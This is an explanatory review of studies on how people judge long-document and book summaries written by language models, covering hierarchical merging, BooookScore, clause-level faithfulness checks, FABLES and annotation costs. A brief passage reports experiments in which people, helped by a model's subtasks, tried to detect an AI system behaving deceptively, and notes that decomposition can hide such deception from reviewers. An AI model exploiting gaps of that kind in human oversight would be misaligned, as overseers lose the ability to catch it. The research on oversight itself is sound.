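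Themes spread thinly over a book can be lost in the same way. Wu and colleagues describe a love or resentment that builds up through many small details, none of which belongs in the summary of its own chapter. The theme may be the most important thing in the novel, but all trace of it is gone by the time the chapter summaries are merged. More careful annotators or more votes per comparison would not help.

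The researchers also have some direct evidence of how much the final summaries lost, from checking how many questions could be answered from them. The questions came from NarrativeQA, a set of questions and answers about books and film scripts. With ordinary final summaries, they judged 10 questions out of 100 to be correctly answerable and another 12 to be partly answerable or possible to infer. When they included the question in the model's instructions at every round, so that the model could look for the answer or keep relevant material, the figures were 29 and 8. All of these numbers are probably too low, because a substantial share of the questions seemed to belong to a different book from the one supplied. Even so, they suggest that the model could have kept much of the missing information, and dropped it because nothing in the passage marked it as important.

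Some errors are easier to catch piece by piece. When the model summarized a prequel to the *Hunger Games* novels, it included characters who appear only in the later books, apparently from its training data. An annotator with the input can see that a name isn't in it and mark the error without knowing the rest of the story.

### Letting annotators consult the book

Wu and colleagues would have preferred annotators to judge how well a merge summarized the corresponding part of the book itself. Annotators would have worked mainly from the model's earlier summaries, but could have turned to the original whenever those summaries were confusing or contradicted one another. The researchers thought this would be especially useful if the model could also answer questions about the text. They didn't try this approach because the model's 2,048-token limit was too small, the software would have become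 more complicated, and the judgments would have been somewhat harder to make.

The tree of summaries would make such checks fairly quick. To trace a claim from the final summary back to the book, an annotator finds the third-round summary it came from, then the second-round and first-round summaries, and finally the passage. Even if she reads every input along that path, and every summary is as long as the rules allow, she reads only around 5,000 tokens. At 260 words a minute, that takes about a quarter of an hour, compared with 12 hours for the book. She could have corrected the marriage proposal this way if she had read a little beyond the passage itself.

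But she would first have to suspect an error. The summary with Oz and Vance as brothers doesn't look wrong, and if a clue is missing from a summary, there is no statement about it for her to trace.

### Models that can take in a whole book

The limit on how much text a model can read at once has since largely disappeared. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* (2026) describes two models that accept a million tokens at a time, nearly 500 times as many as the model in the OpenAI project. Elsewhere, Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages or more, so a typical novel fits easily and a model no longer has to summarize it in pieces. For researchers who still summarize books in pieces, *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) tests ways of bringing the source text back in during later rounds.

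A person judging the summary still needs the same 12 hours to read the book as in 2021. In the OpenAI project, splitting the book helped both the model and the annotators. If a model now writes a summary in one go, splitting mainly helps the annotators, and they have no intermediate summaries to compare or to trace a claim through. Researchers would have to create those separately, perhaps by having a model summarize each chapter.

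Whether splitting makes judging easier depends on the pieces. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss AI safety research tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people make systematic errors of judgment. Proposals for splitting such tasks generally assume that one person can judge each part correctly. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some parts will remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree, such as how relevant a particular experiment is to a conclusion. They still think splitting is worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often that is true.

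Their condition helps make sense of the results on books, even though the paper does not discuss summaries. Accuracy usually meets it, because checking a first-round summary against 450 words is much easier than checking a finished summary against a novel. Coverage often doesn't, because a reader who has only passage 12 of the governess novel has almost no way to tell that the initials on the trunk matter, while someone who has finished the book can easily see it. In that case, the part is harder to judge than the whole once somebody has read the whole book.

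Bowkis and colleagues also describe a problem with recombining the parts. Ten research papers that all support a conclusion are weaker evidence than they seem if they share a mistaken assumption. A merge can mislead an annotator in the same way. If the model has misidentified the narrator in ten neighbouring passages, the ten summaries will agree, and the annotator may take their agreement as a sign that they are right. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the same model wrote all ten summaries and used some of the earlier ones as context for each.

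Recent experiments in which models divided up questions for people give mixed results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a model split each question into subtasks, and people answered the ones on which the model was unsure. On multiple-choice questions about long texts, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than when people answered the whole question without help, but this comparison used at most 30 questions. The model passed only 0.5% of the subtasks for these questions to people, so their answers to those subtasks can explain little of the gain, although people could also change the model's other answers.

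On three sets of questions about deception, splitting did not improve accuracy. The task was to decide whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously, but the model broke this into subtasks about the surface content of the conversation. If the system had been giving gardening advice, the subtasks were about gardening. People could answer every subtask correctly without considering whether the system was being deceptive, much as annotators could judge every passage of the novel without learning that the governess was living under a false name.

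A larger experiment shows a risk in giving people material that a model has already worked on. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used a similar method on 3,957 questions, taking the most common answer from three people each time. With the subtasks, people's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the questions that the model got wrong when it worked alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect. On one of the eight datasets, where they examined the subtasks more closely, the model had already answered 96% of them, so people were mostly reviewing its work. Annotators who judge a merge are in a similar position, since they can check it only against the model's own earlier text.

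## Judging a book summary without reading the book

Someone who hasn't read a book can still tell whether a summary of it makes sense. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) bases its evaluation on that judgment alone. Annotators read summaries written by GPT-4 without seeing the source text, highlighted every part that confused them, and wrote down their questions about each one.

The researchers bought 100 books published within the past year, most of them novels. They avoided classics because models have often seen both the books and their summaries in training. GPT-4 could complete several summaries from an older dataset of famous books when given their opening words. The researchers found no summaries of the new books online.

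The 100 books averaged 190,000 tokens, or roughly 140,000 words. At 260 words a minute, one person would need about 900 hours to read all of them. Four freelancers with experience proofreading English each took 25 books and annotated two summaries of each book. Each summary took about half an hour and cost $15 to annotate. All 200 took 100 hours and cost $3,000.

### Merging and updating

GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so it had to summarize the books in pieces. For one summary of each book, the researchers used hierarchical merging, as in the OpenAI project but with written instructions instead of special training. For the other, they used incremental updating, in which the model summarizes the first passage, then reads each later passage along with the summary so far and rewrites the summary to include what is new. The model tended to add material without removing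 any, so the researchers gave it a separate instruction to compress the summary whenever it grew too long.

An average book has about 46 passages of 4,096 tokens, so the model has to keep a detail from the opening through some 45 updates, as well as the compressions. But updating lets the model read each passage with a summary of the story so far, whereas in merging it first summarizes the later passages without that context. Chang and colleagues thought updating might produce more coherent summaries for this reason. Researchers still use both methods, for example in *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a project on summarizing particular aspects of a book.

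### What confused the annotators

The annotators marked 1,193 problems, 840 in the updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The researchers then sorted the problems by hand into eight types.

| Type of error | What is wrong | Updated, per 100 sentences | Merged, per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | a person, object or place appears without enough context | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Event omission | an event appears, but key details are missing or unclear | 4.25 | 2.27 |
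| Causal omission | a reason or motive is missing or barely explained | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Discontinuity | the story jumps in time or perspective | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Duplication | the same information appears twice | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Salience | a detail adds nothing to the main plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | the summary contradicts itself | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | the spelling, grammar or wording is faulty | 0.82 | 0.71 |

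The updated summaries had 2.4 times as many annotations but only about 1.7 times as many errors per sentence, so their greater length probably explains part of the difference in annotations. Each annotator also seems to have read both summaries of a book, so the first one she read could have given her information missing from the second.

Omissions make up more than half of the errors in both columns, but they are missing details about things the summary mentions. For example, one summary says that "a mysterious man" introduces the main character to a movement called Arrivalism, and the annotator asks who the man is. The method misses anything a summary leaves out entirely, so it reveals little about coverage.

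Some of the confusion may also come from the book. A mystery novel might keep the man's identity secret for 300 pages, and an annotator who hasn't read it can't tell whether the novelist withheld his identity or the model left it out. Annotators can misjudge salience for a similar reason. If a summary of the governess novel mentions the initials on the trunk but omits the revelation that her name is false, an annotator may mark the initials as a pointless detail, when the real fault is the omission.

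### How far to trust the annotations

Precision is the share of marked errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that somebody marked. If a summary has 16 real errors and an annotator marks five passages, four of them correctly, her precision is 80% and her recall is 25%.

Chang and colleagues measured only precision. They first had GPT-4 annotate summaries, giving it definitions of the eight types and two annotated summaries as examples. Some weeks after the original work, the same four annotators judged a mix of human and GPT-4 annotations, without knowing which were which, on books they had not covered before. They upheld 79.7% of the human annotations and 78.2% of GPT-4's. With 1,659 annotations, a gap of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance.

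These figures somewhat overstate agreement because they include partial agreement, where the second person found the passage confusing but thought the question missed the point, was answered elsewhere in the summary, or didn't matter much. Seeing a highlighted passage next to a question may also make readers notice a difficulty they would otherwise have missed.

An earlier study, *SNaC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022), suggests that recall was much lower. It had three annotators independently mark coherence errors in each of 150 book and film summaries, including some by OpenAI's book model. The passages an annotator marked were usually real errors, even when the other two had missed them. But a single annotator found only some of the errors that the other two had marked between them: 71% of the characters who appeared without introduction, 36% of the abrupt scene changes, and 17% of the references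 to events or objects that the summary hadn't explained.

Only one person annotated each summary in BooookScore, so the true number of errors is probably well above 1,193. The exact rates may not apply here, since the earlier summaries were less fluent and had different annotators. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check recall, but cite evidence from Krishna and colleagues that incomplete annotation can still rank systems. That is reasonable if annotators miss about the same share of errors in each system's summaries, which nobody checked in BooookScore.

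Low recall does not justify going back to a single rating. Goyal and colleagues also asked three workers to rate the overall coherence of 100 long summaries from 1 to 5, and their agreement was very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19. When annotators only had to find errors in two to four sentences at a time, the alpha for whether a segment contained a coherence error was 0.69. The overall ratings were also somewhat more closely related to language errors than to coherence errors, and hardly related to abrupt changes of scene, so people who rate a long summary as a whole may partly be rating its grammar.

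The metric that gives BooookScore its name is simple:

BooookScore = sentences with no marked error / all sentences

The updated summaries average 82.1% and the merged ones 89.4% when people annotate them, compared with 82.4% and 90.8% when GPT-4 does. The averages are close even though GPT-4 marked more omissions and fewer repetitions and language errors than people did. Scoring 100 summaries with GPT-4 cost roughly $320 to $800 at the time, compared with $1,500 and 50 hours of work for human annotators.

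### Which summaries people preferred

The researchers also showed the four annotators the two summaries of each book side by side, in random order and without naming the method. Each of the 100 pairs went to one annotator, who answered four questions about it.

| Question | Preferred updating | Preferred merging | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which has the better level of detail? | 83 | 11 | 6 |
| Which has the better structure and pacing? | 35 | 59 | 6 |
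| Which is more logical and easier to understand? | 38 | 53 | 9 |
| Which is better overall? | 44 | 54 | 2 |

Updating wins easily on detail but loses on structure, logic and the overall question. If the annotators had no real overall preference, a split at least as uneven as the overall one would still occur about a third of the time. The split on structure would be much less likely to occur by chance, and the one on logic falls in between.

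Some annotators chose the more detailed summary overall, even though it was less coherent and they couldn't check the extra detail against the book. This would be hard to predict from the error counts alone, which clearly favor merging. A researcher who asked only about detail would recommend updating, although merging would win on structure. The single question about overall quality mostly measures how the four annotators weigh detail against structure. Because each pair was judged only once, it is unclear from the results whether two people would have weighed them the same way.

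### Summaries that make sense but are wrong

Because the books were so long, Chang and colleagues did not try to measure how faithful the summaries were to them. A coherent summary of an invented plot could therefore score 100%.

The real summaries contain milder versions of this problem. In summarizing *A History of Burning*, Janika Oza's novel about an Indian family in Uganda, Claude 2 gave the character Hari the wrong mother. GPT-4 got his parentage right in one place and wrong in another. An annotator without the book could notice only GPT-4's contradiction. Given the book in 88,000-token passages, Claude 2 left out the first generation's entire story. Its summaries in that setting averaged over 90% on BooookScore with either method.

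Vague sentences can also raise the score. GPT-4 tended to add sentences about the characters' resilience and the complexities of love and identity, which say so little that they raise few questions. A summary with 4 confusing sentences out of 20 scores 80%. Adding five such vague sentences raises the score to 84%, unless an annotator marks them as repetitive or irrelevant.

Models can also summarize books from memory, as they did with well-known novels in *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025). Their summaries of *The Man in the High Castle* had less detail than those of *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and left out relevant information or misplaced events and characters.

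A Llama 3.1 summary printed in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, by Litu Ou and Mirella Lapata, gets a central fact of the plot wrong. The book, Lucy Score's *Things We Hide from the Light*, is a romance about a police chief recovering from a shooting. In the model's summary, the shooter is the criminal Duncan Hugo, but according to an expert-written summary, it was Tate Dilton, one of the chief's own officers. The model's summary also mentions Dilton, as a "disgraced police officer", so no gap in the story would prompt an annotator to question it. Checking such a claim may require reading several parts of the book. *LongNovel* (2026), a test of error detection in novel summaries, uses passages of up to about 100,000 tokens, and finding the errors requires comparing chapters that are far apart.

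### Giving the model the source text again

Ou and Lapata wanted to prevent such errors by showing the model parts of the book again while it merges summaries. In their most successful version, a program picks out key sentences from each 8,000-token piece of the book. The model then merges the summaries as usual and uses the selected sentences only to correct factual mistakes. In other versions, the model merges passages from the book instead of the summaries.

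They tested these versions on 151 legal cases and 194 books, mainly with automatic metrics. Versions that gave the model some source text generally scored higher, but the best way to provide it depended heavily on the metric. One version replaced the summaries with passages the model had cited. On the books, with the larger of two models, this version scored 78.4 on AlignScore, which compares a summary with the source text, while ordinary merging scored 57.8. On PRISMA, which compares a summary's facts with those in an expert-written summary, it scored 21.8, while ordinary merging scored 42.2. The researchers read summaries produced by replacement and found that they often dwelt on casual dialogue and scene descriptions, so a summary can stay close to the book's text and still miss the plot.

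The only human judgments covered five summaries of the Lucy Score novel, which the researchers split into claims and checked against the book. The version that used key sentences for correction had 72.7% of its claims correct, compared with 59.1% for ordinary merging and 48.8% for a version that merged the key sentences alone. The first two percentages fit 16 and 13 correct claims out of 22, or 32 and 26 out of 44. Either way, the difference could be chance, and results from one novel are weak evidence about 194.

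Ou and Lapata explain that paying several annotators to read books or legal documents would have been too expensive, so the evidence for an improvement across many books comes from automatic metrics. Human judgments of summaries of one novel give it some support. Even in their best summary of that novel, more than a quarter of the claims were not fully supported by the book.

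## Rating a whole summary or checking each clause

Checking a summary claim by claim, as Ou and Lapata did for one novel, takes more work than giving it a single score. Krishna and colleagues tested whether the extra work makes judgments of faithfulness more consistent. They gathered both kinds of judgment on the same 120 summaries, with three annotators per summary for each kind.

The summaries came from two datasets. SQuALITY contains science-fiction stories of about 5,200 words, with summaries of about 230 words. PubMed contains biomedical papers of about 3,100 words, with their abstracts as summaries. For each dataset, the researchers compared human-written summaries with those of two models. The PubMed models copied heavily from the papers. In one model's summaries, 87% of the two-word sequences also appeared in the paper, and in the other's, 74% did, compared with 54% in the abstracts.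 The researchers therefore prevented these models from copying any run of six words when generating half of their summaries.

### How the annotators worked

Krishna and colleagues found that single sentences often held several facts, so they split the summaries at conjunctions and punctuation, mostly into clauses. An annotator saw one highlighted clause at a time and judged whether the source text supported all of it. In an example from the instructions, the clause is "Lemuel knocks down Retief", but in the story Retief knocks down Lemuel, so the answer is no. The score is the percentage of clauses judged faithful, so a summary with 17 supported clauses out of 20 scores 85.

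For the stories, the researchers reused whole-summary ratings from *SQuALITY* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the dataset. The raters read a story, which takes 20 to 40 minutes, and then scored three summaries for each of five questions about it. They scored each summary from 1 to 100 on correctness, coverage and overall quality. They earned $8 per story, plus another $8 if they hadn't read it before, so each summary cost about $0.50 to $1.10 per rater.

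For the biomedical papers, Krishna and colleagues hired three freelancers with long experience of reading research, two of whom had PhDs in biomedical fields. The freelancers rated each summary's correctness from 0 to 5. The suggested schedule was 15 minutes to read the paper, 5 minutes for each of three summaries, and 5 minutes to adjust the ratings.

Different people checked the clauses. Nine freelancers took a test in which half the clauses contained a swapped name or a negation, and the researchers hired the six who got at least 85% right. They had also tried workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who scored only 62% on such a test, where guessing would give 50%.

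### How far apart the annotators were

Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of annotators' scores for the same summary on a 100-point scale. If three annotators accept 16, 17 and 18 of 20 clauses, their scores are 80, 85 and 90, with a standard deviation of 5. Ratings of 50, 70 and 90 have a standard deviation of 20.

| Summaries | Spread of whole-summary ratings | Spread of clause-by-clause scores |
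|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with copying restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Clause-by-clause scores were closer together in every case, though the difference was small when the models couldn't copy freely.

Both methods ranked the systems in the same order. On SQuALITY, almost any method would put the human-written summaries first, because they averaged 94 for correctness in Wang and colleagues' ratings, while the two models averaged 45 and 35. The order of the two models was less obvious, since raters ranked the better one higher on only 70% of the questions. On PubMed, the model that copied most scored higher for faithfulness than the abstracts did, but it dropped below them once the researchers restricted copying.

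### What averaging does to the spread

An average of many yes-or-no answers varies less than a single answer. The clause-by-clause scores could therefore be closer together even if annotators found clauses no easier to judge than whole summaries.

A rough calculation suggests how much of the effect this explains. On SQuALITY, all three annotators gave the same answer for 82% of clauses. If each annotator independently accepts a given clause with probability p, the chance that all three agree is 1 − 3p(1 − p). An agreement rate of 82% therefore means that p(1 − p), the variance of one answer, averages 0.06. The standard deviation is then

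for one clause: √0.06 ≈ 0.24, or 24 points

for the average of 20 clauses: √(0.06 / 20) ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 points

On PubMed, all three annotators agreed on 74% of clauses. For a summary with twenty clauses, a plausible number at this length, that agreement rate predicts a spread of 6.6 points. The measured spreads were 6.8 and 7.3, so averaging over clauses could account for most of the consistency of the clause-by-clause scores. The small excess might mean that some annotators were generally stricter than others.

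Averaging is still useful. Twenty answers contain more information than one, and if annotators disagree about different clauses for unrelated reasons, the disagreements partly cancel out. However, the lower spread doesn't show that each decision was more reliable. Agreement on single clauses was good but far from perfect, with a kappa of 0.74 on SQuALITY and 0.53 on PubMed.

Lower spread is useful only if the scores still separate good summaries from bad ones, and Krishna and colleagues have some evidence that clause-by-clause scores do. They calculated how well the human scores correlated with automatic metrics, repeating the calculation with many randomly redrawn sets of annotators. On PubMed, the average uncertainty in the correlation was 0.15 with clause-by-clause scores and 0.35 with whole-summary ratings. Squeezing all the scores together would not change the correlation, so the clause-by-clause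 scores do seem to distinguish summaries more reliably.

A precise correlation can still be misleading, as with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written reference. Wang and colleagues found that its correlation with their raters' overall scores was 0.63 across all summaries but −0.07 among the model-written ones. The metric mostly distinguished human-written summaries from model-written ones. *Less is More for Long Document Summary Evaluation by LLMs* (Wu, Iso and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the clause-by-clause scores and reported a problem with the original correlations. For the 40 model-written SQuALITY summaries, it calculated a correlation of −0.33 with ROUGE-1.

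The two methods also differed in ways that more calculation can't correct for. The annotators who checked clauses were different people from those who rated whole summaries. The clause checkers had passed a test on the same kind of task, gave yes-or-no answers instead of numerical ratings, and saw highlighted passages in the source text. Any of these differences could have affected agreement. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that a different interface, scale, clause length or summarization system might have changed their results.

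### Faults that don't change the score

Krishna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to clauses that contain critical facts. In a medical summary, these facts might concern the patients, the treatment, what the researchers compared it with, and the outcome. Evaluators could also weight a fact by how many human-written summaries include it, as the Pyramid method does, though this requires several reference summaries.

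A clause-by-clause score also doesn't measure omissions. In Wang and colleagues' ratings, the better model on SQuALITY averaged 45 for correctness but only 24 for coverage. After reading its summaries, the researchers attributed the relatively high correctness partly to how generic the summaries were. Vague summaries give annotators little to reject, even when they check each clause. Krishna and colleagues studied only faithfulness and caution that their findings may not apply to coverage or coherence.

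### Checking half the clauses

To see whether annotators could do less work, the researchers drew random samples of the clause judgments they had already collected and compared the resulting scores with the full ones. With half the clauses, the Kendall correlation between the two sets of scores was between 0.78 and 0.89. This correlation is the share of summary pairs that both sets put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.78 means the same order for 89% of pairs, and 0.89 means about 95%. Some of this agreement is automatic because the sampled judgments make up half of the full set.

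The spread between annotators was 30% to 40% larger when they checked half the clauses than when they checked all of them. On PubMed, annotators who checked 30% of the clauses or fewer differed more than people who rated whole summaries, so the method lost its main advantage.

The error for a single summary can be large. Take the summary with 17 faithful clauses out of 20, and suppose that an annotator judges every clause correctly but checks only 10, chosen at random. The standard error of the score is

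√((0.85 × 0.15 / 10) × (10 / 19)) ≈ 0.082, or about 8 points

The factor 10/19 accounts for drawing the sample from only 20 clauses. About 11% of the time, the sample misses all three unfaithful clauses and the summary scores 100. Equally often, the sample includes all three and the summary scores 70. Otherwise the score is 80 or 90.

Giving each annotator a different sample reduces this error. If three annotators each check their own random 10 clauses, the sampling error of their average falls to about 5 points, and together they cover 87.5% of the clauses on average. If all three check the same 10, the error stays at 8 points no matter how well they agree. Krishna and colleagues also found that different samples gave more accurate results.

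Partial checking works better for comparing systems than for approving a particular summary. When scores are averaged over 20 summaries like this one, the sampling error is less than 2 points, even with one annotator. But if a summary has a single unfaithful clause, an annotator who checks half the clauses has only an even chance of seeing it. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged that partial checking may miss problems in summaries with very few errors, but they didn't consider this serious for the systems of the time, which made many errors. The limitation matters more as models improve and make fewer errors.

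### Highlighting passages in the source

Another way to save effort is to have a program highlight the source sentences that seem to correspond to a clause, so that annotators don't have to search for them. Earlier researchers had recommended this highlighting for news articles of 400 to 800 words. Krishna and colleagues tested it on stories several times as long.

They first found the best supporting sentences for 125 clauses by hand and tested eight programs on the same clauses. The best program, SuperPAL, had the right sentence among its top three choices 61% of the time, compared with 47% for the next best.

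The researchers then altered 50 clauses by changing names or adding negations, and adjusted the rest of each summary so that it didn't contradict the altered clause. Annotators judged these along with 50 unaltered clauses. They had either no hints, hints from SuperPAL, or sentences the researchers picked by hand.

| Hints | Accuracy | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Median seconds per clause | Median seconds, first five clauses |
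|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 | 115.6 |
| From SuperPAL | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 | 84.6 |
| Picked by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 | 60.4 |

Even the hand-picked hints didn't improve accuracy, so better software for finding relevant sentences probably wouldn't have helped much. The hints did help annotators judge the first few clauses faster, while they were still getting to know the story. After about the first fifth of a summary, annotators worked much faster with or without hints. Hints didn't raise agreement either, which makes it less likely that the highlighted passages explain the earlier difference between the two ways of judging.

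These times also limit how much time partial checking can save. A large part of the work is getting to know the source text, which an annotator has to do whether she checks 10 clauses or 20, so she in effect skips only the quick clauses at the end.

The altered clauses came from human-written summaries that were otherwise accurate. To learn about model-written summaries, the researchers questioned five annotators from the main experiment. Four said the hints were sometimes useful, and one said they were useful. The hints helped most when a summary copied the source almost word for word. When a clause was false, there was often no relevant sentence to highlight, so annotators had to search the document before rejecting the clause. Nearly all said they needed to read the whole source, partly to work out whom the pronouns referred to, and most also searched it for names and other keywords. Krishna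 and colleagues recommend telling annotators to read everything and not to rely on the hints, which could bias their judgments.

### Physicians judging medical answers

A later study, *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), avoided comparing different people by having the same physicians rate each answer both as a whole and sentence by sentence, on separate occasions. Six physicians judged answers to 100 questions from real patients. Each question had one answer by a physician and two by models, and three physicians judged each answer. For the sentence ratings, they judged up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer. The physicians had no long source text to read and relied on their own medical knowledge.

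| Quality judged | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Mention of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The figures are Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options, here one third. Judging sentence by sentence raised agreement on correctness but lowered it on relevance. A background sentence may be relevant only because the next sentence depends on it, so its relevance is hard to judge separately.

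Averaging doesn't explain the gain on correctness, because agreement was still 0.88 when Bologna and colleagues instead counted an answer as incorrect if any of its sentences was. But the gain may be partly due to how few errors there were. The average correctness scores from the sentence ratings were between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. If physicians approved 97% of sentences and chose the other 3% at random, two of them would agree on 94% of sentences, and Randolph's kappa would be 0.91. The measured 0.90 therefore doesn't show that they agreed about which sentences were wrong.

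Agreement about mentions of risk was low with both methods, and it was only 0.27 when the sentence ratings were combined into one verdict. Dividing an answer into sentences doesn't help a physician notice a warning that is missing from all of them. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a checklist of risks might work better.

The two methods also ranked the answers differently, unlike in Krishna and colleagues' experiment. The physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when judged whole and 0.99 when judged sentence by sentence, while the models' answers scored at least 0.92 with either method. The physicians' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that people who rated whole answers mistook length for information, as people may also have done with summaries of Reddit posts. If so, checking each sentence compared correctness more fairly.

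Rating sentence by sentence took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for rating the answer as a whole. Scores based on three sentences correlated strongly (above 0.8) with scores based on six, and rating only three would take about as long as rating the whole answer. Bologna and colleagues recommend checking only some of the sentences for correctness and rating the whole answer for relevance.

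### Adding questions about the source

In *LCFO*, Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2024) cite Krishna and colleagues among the influences on their instructions, but they had people rate whole summaries. The LCFO dataset contains 252 documents averaging 4,800 words, including court opinions, stories, government reports and television scripts. People wrote three summaries of each document, at about 20%, 10% and 5% of its length, and so did each of three models.

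The researchers used 287 annotators, all native English speakers with a language-related degree, and had three of them rate each of about 1,000 sets of summaries. Annotators were instructed to read every line of the document, take notes and identify the main ideas before rating anything. A program matched paragraphs of the document with parts of the summary to help them navigate. Reading the document separately for each set of ratings would take more than 900 hours in total at 260 words a minute.

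Annotators rated faithfulness, coverage, conciseness and readability from 0 to 4, and overall quality from 0 to 10. The instructions tied most of the faithfulness and coverage scores to a rough count of unsupported or missing ideas. A summary got 4 for faithfulness if everything in it came from the source, 3 if one idea didn't, and 2 if more than one didn't. A summary that missed one or two main ideas got 3 for coverage. These definitions give annotators more of a shared standard than "rate this from 1 to 100", although they still have to decide what counts as one idea.

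Annotators also received up to 15 questions about each document and marked whether the summary had enough information to answer each one. Unlike clause checks, these questions can reveal omissions. For a government report on electronic payments, the person who wrote the summaries marked all 15 questions as answerable from the longest summary, 12 from the middle one and 6 from the shortest.

The shortest human-written summaries averaged 6.6 for overall quality, and the shortest by the best model, GPT-4o-mini, averaged 7.3. At the longest length, the human-written summaries scored slightly higher, at 7.8 to 7.5. Costa-jussà and colleagues conclude that people have difficulty writing very short summaries, but add that people may also have difficulty judging them. The instructions may have contributed, since even a summary one-twentieth the length of the document was supposed to include all the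 main ideas.

The questions, like a reference summary, depend on what their writer noticed. The same people wrote the summaries and the questions, and they were told that the answers should cover points in the summaries.

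## Hiring annotators who had already read the book

Annotators need to know the source text to check a summary claim by claim, and a novel takes hours to read. For *FABLES* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues avoided paying for that reading time by hiring people who had already read the book for pleasure. BooookScore, an earlier project involving some of the same researchers, tested only whether summaries made sense.

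The researchers recruited 14 native English speakers on the freelancing site Upwork. The recruits named books from 2023 and 2024 that they had read, and the researchers bought 26 of them. The purchased books averaged about 121,000 tokens, or roughly 90,000 words.

Kim and colleagues, like the BooookScore researchers, avoided books that models had probably seen in training, even though readers of a famous novel would have been easier to find. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) shows how much such exposure can matter by comparing summaries that two models wrote from memory with summaries they wrote from the full text. The judges, which were models rather than people, usually judged the full-text summaries better, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few other works they often judged the summaries from memory better.

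Choosing recent books makes it unlikely that a model has already seen them, but doesn't rule it out. Two of the 26 books came out before 2023, and others had been on sale for a year when the researchers generated the summaries in February 2024. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) point out in *One Thousand and One Pairs* that a model that fails a quiz about a book when it isn't given the text may still have seen the book, and may benefit from that when it gets the text. They recruited readers in the same way for a test based on 67 books. Some of their annotators had advance copies and could work on novels that weren't yet on sale.

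### From a summary to a list of claims

One of the 26 books is *Divine Rivals* by Rebecca Ross, a fantasy romance about two journalists, Iris and Roman, during a war between gods. Kim and colleagues had five models, including Mixtral, summarize each book by hierarchical merging. In Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals*, Roman's father is pressing him to join the family business.

GPT-4 then split this summary into 23 claims. Each claim had to make sense by itself, with names in place of pronouns. One claim was "Roman Kitt is under pressure from his father to join the family business." An annotator who had read the novel marked it unfaithful and explained that Roman's father bribes people to get him his dream job.

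Annotators could mark a claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They explained their decisions and, where they could, quoted the book, which they could search on the same screen. After the last claim, they commented on the whole set of claims, covering omissions, emphasis, the order of events and factual errors. Each annotator did this for all five summaries of a book, in random order, so an annotator's strictness affected the ratings of every model.

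The annotators judged the list of claims, so their verdicts depend on how well GPT-4 split the summary. The researchers traced 100 randomly chosen claims back to the summaries and found that GPT-4 had added nothing. They also compared 20 summaries with their lists and found that 3.8% of the summaries' sentences, most of them generic, had no corresponding claim. The lists still have flaws. The one for Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals* includes the fragment "Dacre, the god of the Underlings", which isn't a claim, and omits a theft of emergency supplies that the summary mentions.

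The process also had no way to detect a failed summary. For Emma Cline's novel *The Guest*, Claude 3 Opus was supposed to merge a summary of the story with a summary of a table of contents, but it produced a refusal with an explanation instead. GPT-4 turned that explanation into claims, and the annotator reported that most of them had nothing to do with the book.

### What the work cost

Annotators earned $200 per book and spent about 11 hours on each, although the time varied a lot. Annotating all 26 books cost $5,200, or $40 for each of the 130 summaries, compared with $15 for a coherence annotation in BooookScore. Each of the 3,158 claims cost about $1.65 and took around five and a half minutes, including time for comments. Krishna and colleagues' annotators typically needed about 40 seconds per clause, but they didn't have to write reasons or look for quotations.

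Karpinska and colleagues estimate that an average book takes at least 8 to 10 hours to read. Paying annotators for that time at the same hourly rate would have added roughly $145 to $180 per book. Hiring people who had already read the books therefore cut the cost by a little under half. The cost is still high enough to discourage other researchers. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* gives it as a reason its human evaluation covers only one novel.

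### What the readers found wrong

Annotators marked 77% of all claims faithful, 13% partly supported and 8% unfaithful, and could not verify the other 2%. Only five summaries had all their claims marked faithful according to the paper's main text, or four according to its appendix. Claude 3 Opus did best, with 91% of its claims faithful, followed by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo with 78% each, GPT-3.5 Turbo with 72% and Mixtral with 69%. Newer models have replaced all five, so the ranking is of historical interest.

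The kinds of error show more about what a judge has to know. The researchers set aside 42 unclear cases and classified the other 205 unfaithful claims. Some claims had several parts and received several labels, so the percentages are shares of all labels.

| What the claim is about | Share | A rejected claim | The reader's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
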